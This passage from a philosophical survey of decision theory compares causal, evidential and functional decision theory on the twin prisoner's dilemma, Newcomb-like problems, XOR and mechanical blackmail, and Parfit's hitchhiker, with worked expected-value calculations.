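The threshold is low because one possible mistake costs far more than the other. Cooperating when the other person's choice has nothing to do with yours costs $1,000, while defecting against a perfect twin costs $999,000. The threshold is higher when the two losses are closer in size. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* uses prison terms: one year each if both prisoners stay silent, five each if both confess, and ten for a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses and goes free. If p is the probability that both make the same choice, staying silent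 means an expected 10 − 9p years and confessing an expected 5p, so EDT recommends silence only if p is above 10/14, or about 71%.

Frequent agreement is not enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. Suppose 99 people in 100 defect, each choosing independently. Two strangers will choose alike about 98% of the time. But if one of them cooperates, the other is still 99% likely to defect, so the assumption that p is the same for both acts fails. EDT recommends cooperating only if the agent's cooperation makes the other person's more probable, by more than a tenth of a percentage point with the payoffs in the table.

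### Newcomb's problem with a person for a predictor

The table above has the same figures as the one for Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems differ only in inessential details. In his version, each prisoner may take a transparent box with $1,000 in it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand behind. Each prisoner therefore knows that nothing she does now can affect whether she gets the million. The same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the million depends on a forecast instead of the other prisoner's choice.

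Lewis removes this difference step by step. The forecast doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome could support a prediction of what the agent does, even if nobody forms a belief about her. One such process is to make a replica of her, put it in a replica of her situation, and see whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy or a pattern of beads on an abacus. It may also be quite unreliable, and Lewis derived the 0.5005 threshold to show how unreliable it could be. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

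If Lewis is right, nobody can consistently take one box and defect against a sufficiently similar partner, or take both boxes and cooperate. Lewis would take both boxes and defect, and calls defecting "ratting" because he considers it rational. He also uses the equivalence to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to teach us anything, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

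Philosophers still dispute the equivalence. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends it against José Luis Bermúdez, and Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the agents know. For CDT and EDT, the equivalence looks secure whenever the payoffs, probabilities and causal relations match, because those theories consider nothing else. FDT's recommendation also depends on why the replica is reliable, just as it depends on how Newcomb's predictor works.

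### The argument from dominance

Lewis's case for defecting does not mention expected utility. The twin will defect or not regardless of what the agent does, and either way the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, set out the matching argument for Newcomb's problem premise by premise. For the twins it runs:

1. The twin will either cooperate or defect, and the agent has no causal influence over which.
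2. If the twin cooperates, the agent gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating.
3. If the twin defects, the agent gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating.
4. It is irrational to choose an act if another act would turn out better in every possible circumstance, where the agent has no causal influence over which circumstance obtains.

So the agent should defect. The first three premises are part of the problem, which leaves the fourth.

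Without its condition about causal influence, that premise would imply that a student with an exam coming up should not study, since she would rather have had the fun whether she passes or fails. Both sides therefore agree that dominance reasoning works only when the circumstances are independent of the choice. The causal theorist requires causal independence, and the twin's choice meets that requirement. A defender of FDT also requires that the circumstances not depend on the output of the agent's procedure, and the twin's choice does depend on it.

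Yudkowsky and Soares reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that each theory has its own notion of dominance. On the evidential notion, for example, refraining from smoking "dominates" smoking in the lesion problem. They think the causal argument merely restates how CDT evaluates acts, but this goes too far. As Spencer and Wells show, CDT's rule entails the fourth premise, but the premise is much weaker than the full rule, and people who have never heard of CDT find "either way, I get more" convincing. Because the premise is plausible in itself, it can support CDT even though it is weaker than the theory.

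Although Spencer and Wells favour taking both boxes, they point out a different weakness in the fourth premise. They describe an agent who can press a white or a black button with either hand. Each button is connected to a box, and a predictor has put $100 in the box she expects the agent not to choose. The predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones, and pressing with the right hand earns a $5 bonus. Whichever box holds the money, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. But an agent who uses her right hand can expect only 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while one who uses her left can expect $50. Spencer and Wells think the agent should use her left hand, so they reject the premise.

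They replace it with a narrower rule. An agent should do what CDT recommends whenever she can know both which act she will choose and that CDT ranks this act highest. With the buttons she cannot know both, because as soon as she expects to press one, the other looks better. In the twin's dilemma, she can know that she will defect and that, according to CDT, defecting is $1,000 better. Under the narrower rule, she should therefore still defect. But the rule still works out what would happen if she cooperated by holding the twin's choice fixed, which is what her critics reject.

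The dominance argument leaves the two sides in the same stalemate over the twin prisoner's dilemma as over Newcomb's problem. FDT's reply shows that one can consistently reject the fourth premise, but not that the premise is false. Schwarz, who sides with CDT, similarly says of a blackmail case that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### Twins who cannot differ

The best reason to hold fixed the match between the two choices, rather than the twin's choice itself, comes from a version in which the twins must agree. Suppose they are two copies of one deterministic program, far apart, receiving exactly the same inputs. Unless one malfunctions, they will make the same choice. Two of the four outcomes in the table are then impossible, which leaves a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

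Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, describes a person with a perfect double in the other half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at one here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing", which he considers just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done. He thinks that Lewis's own points lead to this conclusion and that Lewis failed to accept it.

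CDT's calculations look peculiar in such a case. If one copy thinks the other has a 5% chance of cooperating, CDT values cooperating at $50,000 and defecting at $51,000. But the copy knows she will get neither amount, because she will get a million if she cooperates and a thousand if she defects. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. A CDT agent who left with $1,000 will say that she would have got nothing by taking one box, although that would require the perfect predictor to have made a mistake.

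Causal theorists also lose some of their usual replies. They say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, but nobody hands out rewards in the twin case, where the only other party is an agent exactly like the first, facing the same choice. Spencer and Wells attribute one-boxers' wealth to good fortune, since one-boxers choose in rooms that contain more money. A causal theorist could likewise call cooperators lucky in their partners, but "lucky" is a strained description when the partner cooperates because she is a copy of the cooperator.

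*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, says that an agent would do better to cooperate with an opponent who is certain to act identically. It also notes that many decision theorists disagree. Lewis, for one, would defect even if the prisoners were certain that they would decide alike.

Lewis's position can't be rejected just because it involves imagining the impossible. A deterministic program with fixed inputs can make only one choice, so anyone who compares two options for it is imagining at least one thing that cannot happen. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT does this as much as CDT. The theories differ in what else they change when imagining that the program chooses differently. CDT changes only one copy's choice, while FDT changes both. Changing only one means supposing that the two are not copies, which the agent knows to be false. For these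 twins, that seems a good reason to prefer FDT's way of imagining the alternatives.

The objection that a CDT agent imagines an impossible outcome is much weaker when the twins can differ. If they choose alike with probability p = 0.6, they choose differently four times in ten, so an agent who imagines defecting while her partner cooperates is imagining something that often happens.

### The twin who cares

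Schwarz accepts that twins who stay silent serve one year each while twins who confess serve five, and asks whether evolution should then have favoured silence. He answers that evolution could instead have produced cooperation by making agents care about each other. If a prisoner minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, even CDT recommends silence. Her silence reduces their combined sentence from ten years to two if the clone is silent, and leaves it at ten if the clone confesses.

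With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, cooperating costs a CDT agent $1,000 and gives her twin an extra $1,000,000. If she values her twin's money at more than a thousandth of her own, she will cooperate, whatever she expects the twin to do.

*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong essay, objects that making the twins care about each other changes the problem instead of solving it, and notes that Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. The objection is correct about the original problem, in which neither twin cares about the other. But Schwarz's answer to that problem is that a selfish twin should confess. He proposes the caring agent as the kind of agent to build.

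The proposal concedes that a disposition to cooperate is worth having. Schwarz even allows that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT. He does not concede that a selfish twin who cooperates is choosing rationally. (He first called FDT's advice to the twins "insane" and later withdrew the word for this case, but not his verdict.)

Caring about a twin is different from reasoning as FDT does, though the two are easy to confuse. In the discussion of *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, another LessWrong essay, one participant rejects the idea that FDT brings in concern for others, pointing out that FDT has no values of its own and that the agent in the twin's dilemma gives the twin's welfare no weight. A caring CDT agent would cooperate even with a stranger who was sure to defect, while a selfish FDT agent would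 not. Schwarz acknowledges that the caring CDT agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because nobody else would gain from the $1,000 she left behind, but he argues that such situations practically never arise.

### Partners who are merely similar

FDT can also recommend cooperating with an imperfect twin, though for a different reason from EDT's. Let q be the agent's probability that the same procedure produces both her choice and the other person's, and suppose the two choices are otherwise unrelated. Choosing the output "cooperate" then raises the probability of the other person's cooperation by q, which is worth q × $1,000,000, and it costs $1,000. So she cooperates when q is above 0.001. If unrelated people cooperate half the time, a q of 0.001 means the two choose alike with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, the same threshold as before.

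This simple model treats two procedures as either the same or unrelated, but it is hard to say how alike they must be to count as the same. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) holds that mere similarity between decision functions is relevant, and that FDT can take it into account while CDT cannot. It also says that an FDT agent stops cooperating when she meets an agent with a different decision function, such as a CDT agent. With the payoffs above, however, she has to be more than 99.9% sure that the other's choice is unrelated to hers before she defects. A CDT agent that is even modestly good at passing as a twin could therefore collect $1,001,000 and leave her with nothing, though her mistake would cost her only the $1,000 she would have got by defecting.

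The other agent can be the same person at a later date. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a trip to the gym at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen trips. Their CDT agent skips today's trip because going is neither necessary nor sufficient for her to go next week. Their FDT agent goes because she sees that next week's decision will be relevantly similar to today's. The example assumes that going today doesn't help form a habit. If it did, a CDT agent might go too.

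### Ten voters

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the idea to a group. Voting costs an agent $1,000, and she receives $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. If the ten know that they all follow FDT, each reasons that the same procedure will determine all ten decisions. She ends up with $999,000 if the procedure outputs "vote" and nothing if it outputs "stay home", so she votes.

A CDT agent will pay the $1,000 to vote if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine will all vote, because her vote is worth $1,000,000 times that probability. If she thinks the others decide independently, each of them needs to be only a little over 46% likely to vote. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore overstate how confident CDT agents must be when they say that all ten would stay home unless they were already convinced that the others would vote.

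Staying home does not dominate voting the way defecting dominates cooperating. CDT agents will all do whichever they expect one another to do. CDT does not determine which expectation they should begin with, while FDT agents reach the better result without needing one. A CDT agent among nine committed voters would vote too, although she would defect against a twin who was certain to cooperate. So FDT has an advantage in coordinating a group in this example, but CDT does not recommend that anyone turn down a million dollars.

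### Where EDT and FDT still agree

An EDT agent also cooperates with her twin, and she votes if her own vote is good enough evidence that the others will vote too. Neither case is a reason to prefer FDT to EDT. To distinguish the two theories, we need a case where the agents' choices are correlated for some reason other than a shared procedure.

Suppose two strangers who reason quite differently have both had the same drink. There is an equal chance that it was one that leads 60% of people to cooperate or one that leads 40% to cooperate, and neither stranger knows which. The second stranger has a 52% chance of having cooperated if the first cooperates, and a 48% chance if the first defects. Under EDT, the first stranger's expected payoff is $520,000 for cooperating and $481,000 for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating. Under FDT, the chance is 50% either way, so the expected payoffs are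 $500,000 and $501,000, and FDT recommends defecting.

But the drink has the same role as the bodily state that causes Coco's taste for chocolate. If the drink works by putting people in a generous mood, the agent can notice her mood before she chooses, and the tickle defence applies. EDT would then recommend defecting as well.

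## The termite letter: paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein designed a problem in which an EDT agent goes after good news however well she knows her own moods and cravings. In their first version, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the agent was a computer program that trades shares. Later papers use a version about termites, known as XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is programmers' shorthand for "one or the other, but not both".)

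A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor known for his honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if he sent her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter in exactly two cases: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. The letter explains all this. Suppose he never makes a mistake and one house in a hundred has termites.

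| | She would pay on getting the letter | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| House is sound (99%) | Letter comes; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |
| House has termites (1%) | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter comes; she loses $1,000,000 |

Once the letter arrives, only the top left and bottom right cells remain possible. An EDT agent pays because she reasons that if she pays, the house is sound and she will lose $1,000, but if she refuses, it has termites and she will lose $1,000,000.

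Her payment does nothing about termites, and across all houses payers lose more:

Payer: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refuser: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Termites cost both kinds of owner $10,000 on average. The payer loses another $990 to the predictor.

The loss is far larger in the share-trading version, where a scandal that would cost the program $150 million has a 0.4% chance of happening and the demand is for $100 million. A program that follows EDT pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. It loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a program that refuses.

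The predictor doesn't have to be infallible either. Suppose his forecasts are right 99% of the time for both payers and refusers. A refuser who gets the letter then has a 50% chance of having termites, and a payer who gets it has about a 0.01% chance. An EDT agent still pays, because it expects to lose $500,000 if it refuses and about $1,100 if it pays.

Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, describes how the predictor could make a business of this. He checks which buildings are free of termites and writes to every EDT agent in town who owns one and can afford $1,000. Refusers with sound buildings never hear from him, since the letter would be false. If he writes to a refuser who does have termites, she has had a valuable warning for nothing. Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail", and it is a poor fit: the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything. (When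 a blackmailer makes a real threat, CDT agents may pay too.)

### Two ways of refusing

CDT and FDT agents both keep their money. Let p be the probability a CDT agent assigns, after reading the letter, to her house having termites. Paying can't affect whether it has them, so she expects to lose p × $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 more if she pays. She therefore refuses whatever p is. If she knows that she will refuse, she learns from the letter that she has termites, so p is 1.

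An FDT agent's graph has an extra variable, the output of her procedure when it receives the letter as input:

```
Output for "letter" → Letter
Output for "letter" → Act → Payoff
Termites → Letter → Act
Termites → Payoff
```

The predictor models the FDT agent's output, so that output helps determine whether the letter comes, but it doesn't affect whether there are termites. A policy of paying loses $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing loses $10,000, so the agent refuses.

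Soares and Levinstein present her reasoning as a dominance argument. If there are termites, they say, she would lose $1,001,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing; if there are none, she would lose $1,000 by paying and nothing by refusing. The $1,001,000 figure doesn't fit FDT, because when the house has termites and the procedure returns "pay", the predictor sends no letter and nobody collects the $1,000. Refusing still dominates, since the two outputs tie if there are termites and refusing is $1,000 better if there are none.

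The CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares show this by asking each, after she has found her termites, what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and she would have lost another $1,000. As in Newcomb's problem, she is describing a world in which an infallible predictor was wrong. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, but the house would still have had termites.

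### Managing the news

Paying gives the EDT agent good news about something she can't affect, just as giving up chocolate would for Coco. Lewis condemned this as an irrational policy of "managing the news" in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), with Newcomb problems in mind.

Isaacs and Levinstein locate the fault in a single term of EDT's formula. They adapt their notation from Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020). Let K stand for the possible states of everything the act A does not influence. Then, slightly simplified,

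EDT: value of A = Σ P(K | A) × (expected utility of A given K)

CDT: value of A = Σ P(K) × (expected utility of A given K)

The formulas differ only in whether supposing the act changes the probability of each state. In the termite problem, K is either "termites" or "no termites". Once the letter has come, EDT uses P(termites | A), which is 0 for paying and 1 for refusing, while CDT uses the same probability of termites for both acts.

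Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem is a poor way to show it. An FDT agent also takes one box, and FDT's formula uses P(K), just as CDT's does. FDT counts the prediction among the things the agent's decision influences, so the prediction is not part of K. One-boxing alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is managing the news. A better test is a problem in which CDT and FDT recommend against the act that brings good news, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept XOR blackmail as one.

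Knowing herself better would not stop the EDT agent from paying. Coco's craving had already given him whatever evidence eating would have given him, so eating told him nothing more about his body. The homeowner has no such substitute for her own act, because the letter concerns the act itself. Let T again be a full description of her beliefs and desires. As long as she gives both acts some chance,

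P(termites | letter, T and she refuses) = 1

P(termites | letter, T and she pays) = 0

whatever T contains. Ratification doesn't help either. Suppose she has decided to pay and asks whether she would still prefer to. If she kept her money after all, the letter would be true only if she had termites, so she sticks to paying.

All this assumes that the predictor foresees whether the owner will actually pay. Suppose instead that he reads her settled disposition, and that people sometimes act out of character. An owner who knows she is disposed to pay could then infer from the letter that her house is sound, and refusing at the last minute would give her no further evidence about it. The tickle defence would work, and she could keep her $1,000. But if she reasons this way whenever a letter comes, she isn't disposed to pay. Also, in the problem as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, the letter is about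 what she will do, not her disposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the only way to stop an EDT agent from paying is to make her certain that she won't, so that she can't condition on paying. They borrow an objection from the causal theorist James Joyce, who argues that EDT can hardly be the correct theory of rational choice if its agents do well only when somebody else works out the best act and convinces them that they will choose it.

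### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of the same fault without a predictor. An agent can take either $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of hitting her brain and making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she will need a hospital check-up costing $1,000.

Suppose an EDT agent is almost certain that she will take the $1. When she imagines taking the $100, the most likely explanation is that a ray has hit her, so she expects $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1 instead. Her fear is well founded, because she takes the $100 only when a ray makes her do it. CDT and FDT agents who were told that they would almost certainly take the $1 would take the $100 anyway and prove the prediction false.

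The example depends on the agent starting out strangely sure that she won't decide on the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the EDT agent takes the $1 only if she thought her chance of deciding on the $100 was less than about 1 in 110,000. If she starts out undecided, she takes the $100. An evidentialist could also say that the agent should condition on deciding to take the $100, not on her hand closing around it, because the decision isn't evidence of a ray.

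Neither answer works for the termite letter. The homeowner pays unless she starts out certain that she will refuse, and her decision to pay is as good a sign of a sound house as the payment itself.

### Do the payers do better?

An evidentialist may accept that she should pay, and point to what happens to people who get the letter. Out of 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, 9,900 payers get the letter, and all of them have sound houses and lose $1,000 each. Only 100 refusers get it, and all of them have termites and lose $1,000,000 each. The homeowner has the letter, and everyone who got it and paid had a sound house. One-boxers argue in much the same way when they point out that people who take one box leave with the million.

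The count leaves out the 100 payers who have termites and get no letter. If a refuser who got the letter had been a payer, she would have been one of those 100, with the same termites and no warning. Recipients who pay are better off than recipients who refuse only because the predictor writes to payers with termite-free houses and refusers with infested ones.

The evidentialist is consistent. She always compares people who share all her evidence, which is also why she takes both boxes when she can see inside them. But she can no longer say without qualification that people who follow EDT end up richer. They are richer among those who receive the letter, but $990 poorer on average among all homeowners.

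Isaacs and Levinstein want to deprive EDT of the appeal to results altogether. In their case, described earlier, the captive John sees a red or green light that is evidence of whether he faces torture. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red as well, and he then forgets the round. Counting red lights shows what an EDT agent gets for his dollar. Take 2,000 Johns, with the coin landing tails for exactly half of them:

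| | Red lights seen | Seen by men who face torture | Share | Men who face torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Everybody pays | 2,180 | 1,890 | 86.7% | 1,000 |

Paying adds red lights, and half of the added lights are shown to men who will go free. Each red light is therefore less alarming, but just as many men face torture, and those who paid are a dollar or two poorer. One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that this question counts against EDT here.

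They consider this case stronger evidence than the termite letter for two reasons. First, it needs no extraordinary predictor, since John only has to know that he would do the same thing whenever he saw red. Second, an EDT agent in John's place tampers directly with the signal he is about to receive. Readers who think memory loss makes John irrational can replace the second round with a twin who is sure to choose as he does.

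Isaacs and Levinstein also distinguish John's payment from one that an EDT agent would make in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the experimenters will show her what is in box B unless she pays them $1. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so the predictor has probably left the box empty. She pays to stay ignorant because she can already tell that looking would lead her to make a bad choice later, whereas John pays only to avoid bad news.

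Lewis also accused EDT of commending the ostrich as rational. Ahmed replies that this would be fair only if EDT recommended tampering directly with your own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because learning that you have taken it is no evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't insist on a definition of "ostrich-like", but they object that John wastes his dollar.

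The case relies on a view about what John should believe when he can't tell which round he is in. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, learning where you are in the world should not change your beliefs about what the world is like. If the thesis is right, John learns only that he sees red at least once. His chance of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, so an EDT agent keeps the dollar. Most specialists reject the thesis, and it makes no difference in the version with one bright and one dim light.

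In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), Conitzer had already used this kind of uncertainty against EDT. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the wakings apart. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of a half or a third. A Dutch book is a set of bets that somebody will accept even though together they guarantee a loss. Conitzer constructs one for a variant of the problem and argues that an EDT agent will accept the bets whichever of the two probabilities is right.

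The argument works only if the agent's act is evidence about what she would do in situations similar but not identical to her present one. An evidentialist might dispute that premise, but she can't do so in John's case, because Isaacs and Levinstein stipulate that he is certain to treat bright and dim red lights alike.

### Choosing before the letter comes

An EDT agent who hears about the predictor in advance wants to refuse. Before any letter arrives, her plan is no evidence about whether her house has termites, and the chance is 1% either way. Her expected loss is $10,990 if she plans to pay and $10,000 if she plans to refuse, so she would pay up to $990 for a contract that bound her to refuse. Without the contract, she pays when the letter comes. Similarly, a CDT agent who hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction is made wants to bind herself to one-boxing, but without a commitment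 she takes both boxes.

The general remedy in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* is to choose a policy instead of an act, as updateless decision theory does. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this can only help, because an agent who chooses policies can always choose the policy of acting as though she had updated on her observations, while one who updates first sometimes can't follow the best policy.

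Soares and Fallenstein apply the remedy to CDT, but an evidentialist can use it too. She then refuses to pay when she gets the termite letter. If she were in John's place, she would also keep her dollar, because the coin has an even chance of landing tails whatever her policy is. She still takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with her twin.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests how an evidentialist might move towards the same position without ignoring what she has observed. If the predictor makes his forecast by simulating her, she has to reason without knowing whether she is the real homeowner or the simulation.

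Whether she then refuses depends on how she handles that uncertainty. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation in which she reads the letter, and the simulated owner cares about the real owner's money. Then someone reads the letter whether or not the house has termites. If she concludes that reading it rules nothing out, she puts the chance of termites at 1% whether she pays or refuses, so she refuses. But she might instead weight each possibility by the number of readers it contains. She then puts the chance of termites at about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. That difference is worth nearly $15,000 to her, so she pays.

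Choosing policies is the more dependable fix, but it requires the homeowner to set aside evidence she already has. Once she has read the letter, EDT would normally treat her refusal to pay as proof of termites, yet she must refuse anyway because refusing looked better before the letter arrived. Under the same rule, an agent facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes leaves behind $1,000 that she can see. An evidentialist who accepts these results agrees with FDT about the letter and both versions of Newcomb's problem, but she may still disagree about Coco. If his bodily state also affects which policy he chooses, then choosing to abstain is evidence that he won't get a headache, and she needs the tickle defence to conclude that he should eat the chocolate.

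## Blackmail aimed at those who would pay

Paying the $1,000 demanded in the termite letter gives the homeowner good news but doesn't affect whether she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer whose victims do get something in return for paying, and both CDT and EDT agents pay him.

In the problem Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has found a secret that would ruin both him and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it on the internet, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. He wants the money but is afraid of exposure, so he forecasts what she would do on receiving a demand and starts the program only if he expects her to pay. The program then sends her the demand automatically. They adapted the problem from *Toward Idealized Decision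 Theory*, in which a researcher threatens a share-trading program with a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and asks for $100 million.

The blackmailer gains $1,000 from starting the program if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so it is worth starting only if he is more than 99.9% sure she will pay.

An agent who receives the demand knows that the program is running. Under CDT, paying will cost her $1,000 and refusing will cost her $1,000,000. EDT gives the same figures, since it takes the demand as given and conditions on each act. Agents of both kinds pay, and the blackmailer can predict this, so he knows he can safely threaten them.

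An FDT agent chooses an output for the input "demand", and the blackmailer's forecast depends on that output:

```
Output for "demand" → Forecast → Program → Payoff
Output for "demand" → Act → Payoff
```

If the output is "pay", he starts the program and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", he doesn't start it and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and if his forecasts are perfect, she never has to carry out the refusal.

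So when she considers refusing, she is mostly considering a world in which she received no demand. Schwarz points out that "if she refused" can't mean this in ordinary English, because anyone who refuses a demand has received one. Under FDT, she has to consider instead what would happen if her procedure returned "refuse" for that input.

### How good the blackmailer has to be

Suppose he recognises every agent who would pay, but wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability q. The average losses are

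Paying: $1,000

Refusing: q × $1,000,000

FDT recommends refusing only when q, the blackmailer's chance of error, is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of q = 0.09%, where a refuser loses $900 on average. Their FDT agent refuses even after she receives the demand, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose the full $1,000,000. They add that she would pay if q were 0.011%, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, and she would pay.

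In general, the threshold is the demand divided by the damage. It is low here because the blackmailer asks for so little. In the share-trading version the threshold is 100/150, so FDT recommends refusing unless the researcher would wrongly threaten at least two-thirds of refusers. An FDT agent therefore limits what a fallible blackmailer can extract from her. If q is 5%, she will pay up to $50,000 to keep a million-dollar secret, while a CDT agent will pay up to $1,000,000.

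Some blackmailers don't make forecasts. If one threatens everybody whose secrets he finds, the agent's decision doesn't affect whether he threatens her. Refusing then costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent pays like anyone else. Even a small share of such blackmailers can change her policy. Suppose one blackmailer in fifty is indiscriminate, the other forty-nine always predict correctly and threaten only people who would pay, and she can't tell their demands apart. Refusing loses $20,000 on average and paying loses $1,000, so FDT recommends paying.

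A blackmailer can also be 99.9% sure that a stranger will pay without studying her, if nearly everyone around her pays. If he can't tell an FDT agent from the CDT agents in the same population, he will threaten her whatever her policy is, so she should pay. FDT's reputation for resisting blackmail depends on blackmailers who are very good at spotting refusers, or who demand a large share of what they threaten to destroy.

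### A lift out of the desert

FDT agents also pay in some cases where CDT and EDT agents would keep their money. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she would withdraw once they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

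Once she has reached the city, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent agrees, because learning that she had paid would only mean learning that she was $1,000 poorer. If they know this about themselves, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind. An FDT agent compares the average losses from two outputs for the input "safe in the city":

Paying: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

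Not paying: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

She pays, and so she usually gets the lift.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher. In both, the agent gets something worth $1 million only if a predictor expects her to give up $1,000 after learning that she has it. In the payoffs below, death in the desert counts as zero, and an agent who finds box B empty takes both boxes.

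| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor expects the agent to give up $1,000, and she does | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The predictor expects it, and she doesn't | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor doesn't expect it | $0 | $1,000 |

Each payoff in the box problem is $1,000 higher than the matching payoff in the hitchhiker problem. Adding the same amount to every outcome can't change which policy is best, so an agent who cares only about these payoffs should treat the two problems the same way.

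Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay but that someone who can see the million should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording is responsible, because the story about the boxes draws attention to the money left behind and the one about the desert to dying. A hitchhiker who refused to pay would also be betraying someone who had saved her life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

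But if readers want the hitchhiker to pay for moral reasons, their judgement isn't about how to get the most money, and it doesn't support FDT. A reader of Schwarz's blog who signs as D proposed a case without a promise or a rescue, and Schwarz tidied it up. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying she had read the FDT paper and worked out that, according to the theory, he should return the $9. This amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Under FDT, Fred should hand over the $9, because $11 is better than $10. In D's original version, Fred had earned the $20 by walking Alice's dog, and keeping all of it hardly seems like a mistake.

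The hitchhiker and the blackmail victim also differ in whether their policies have helped them by the time they act. An FDT agent who reaches the city, or sees a full box, gives up $1,000 after receiving something worth a million, and this happens to her nearly every time. She receives a demand from a good forecaster only when her policy of refusing has failed to protect her.

### Precommitment and information

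Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing with transparent boxes partly by pointing out that CDT and EDT agents, if warned, would commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 behind. With the figures above, this would raise their expected payoff by $979,010, and a similar commitment in the desert would raise it by the same amount. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though you had. Real commitments take foresight and often cost money, while FDT agents get the benefit without them. They also think a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that an agent stop following it before such problems arise.

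Burgess and Joyce accept that CDT gives this advice and see nothing irrational in it. A person who had a reason to make a commitment may no longer have it once the chance to commit has passed. In January, a homeowner has good reason to insure her house against fire. If she forgets, and the house is still standing in December, she has no reason to send the insurer the premium for that year.

A defender of FDT will answer that the driver based her offer on a forecast of the hitchhiker's payment, while the insurer did not base anything on a forecast of that December payment. The cases do differ in this way, but whether this difference should matter to someone already in the city is the original dispute over Newcomb's problem. The argument from precommitment will therefore mainly persuade people who already think that a forecast can count as depending on a later choice.

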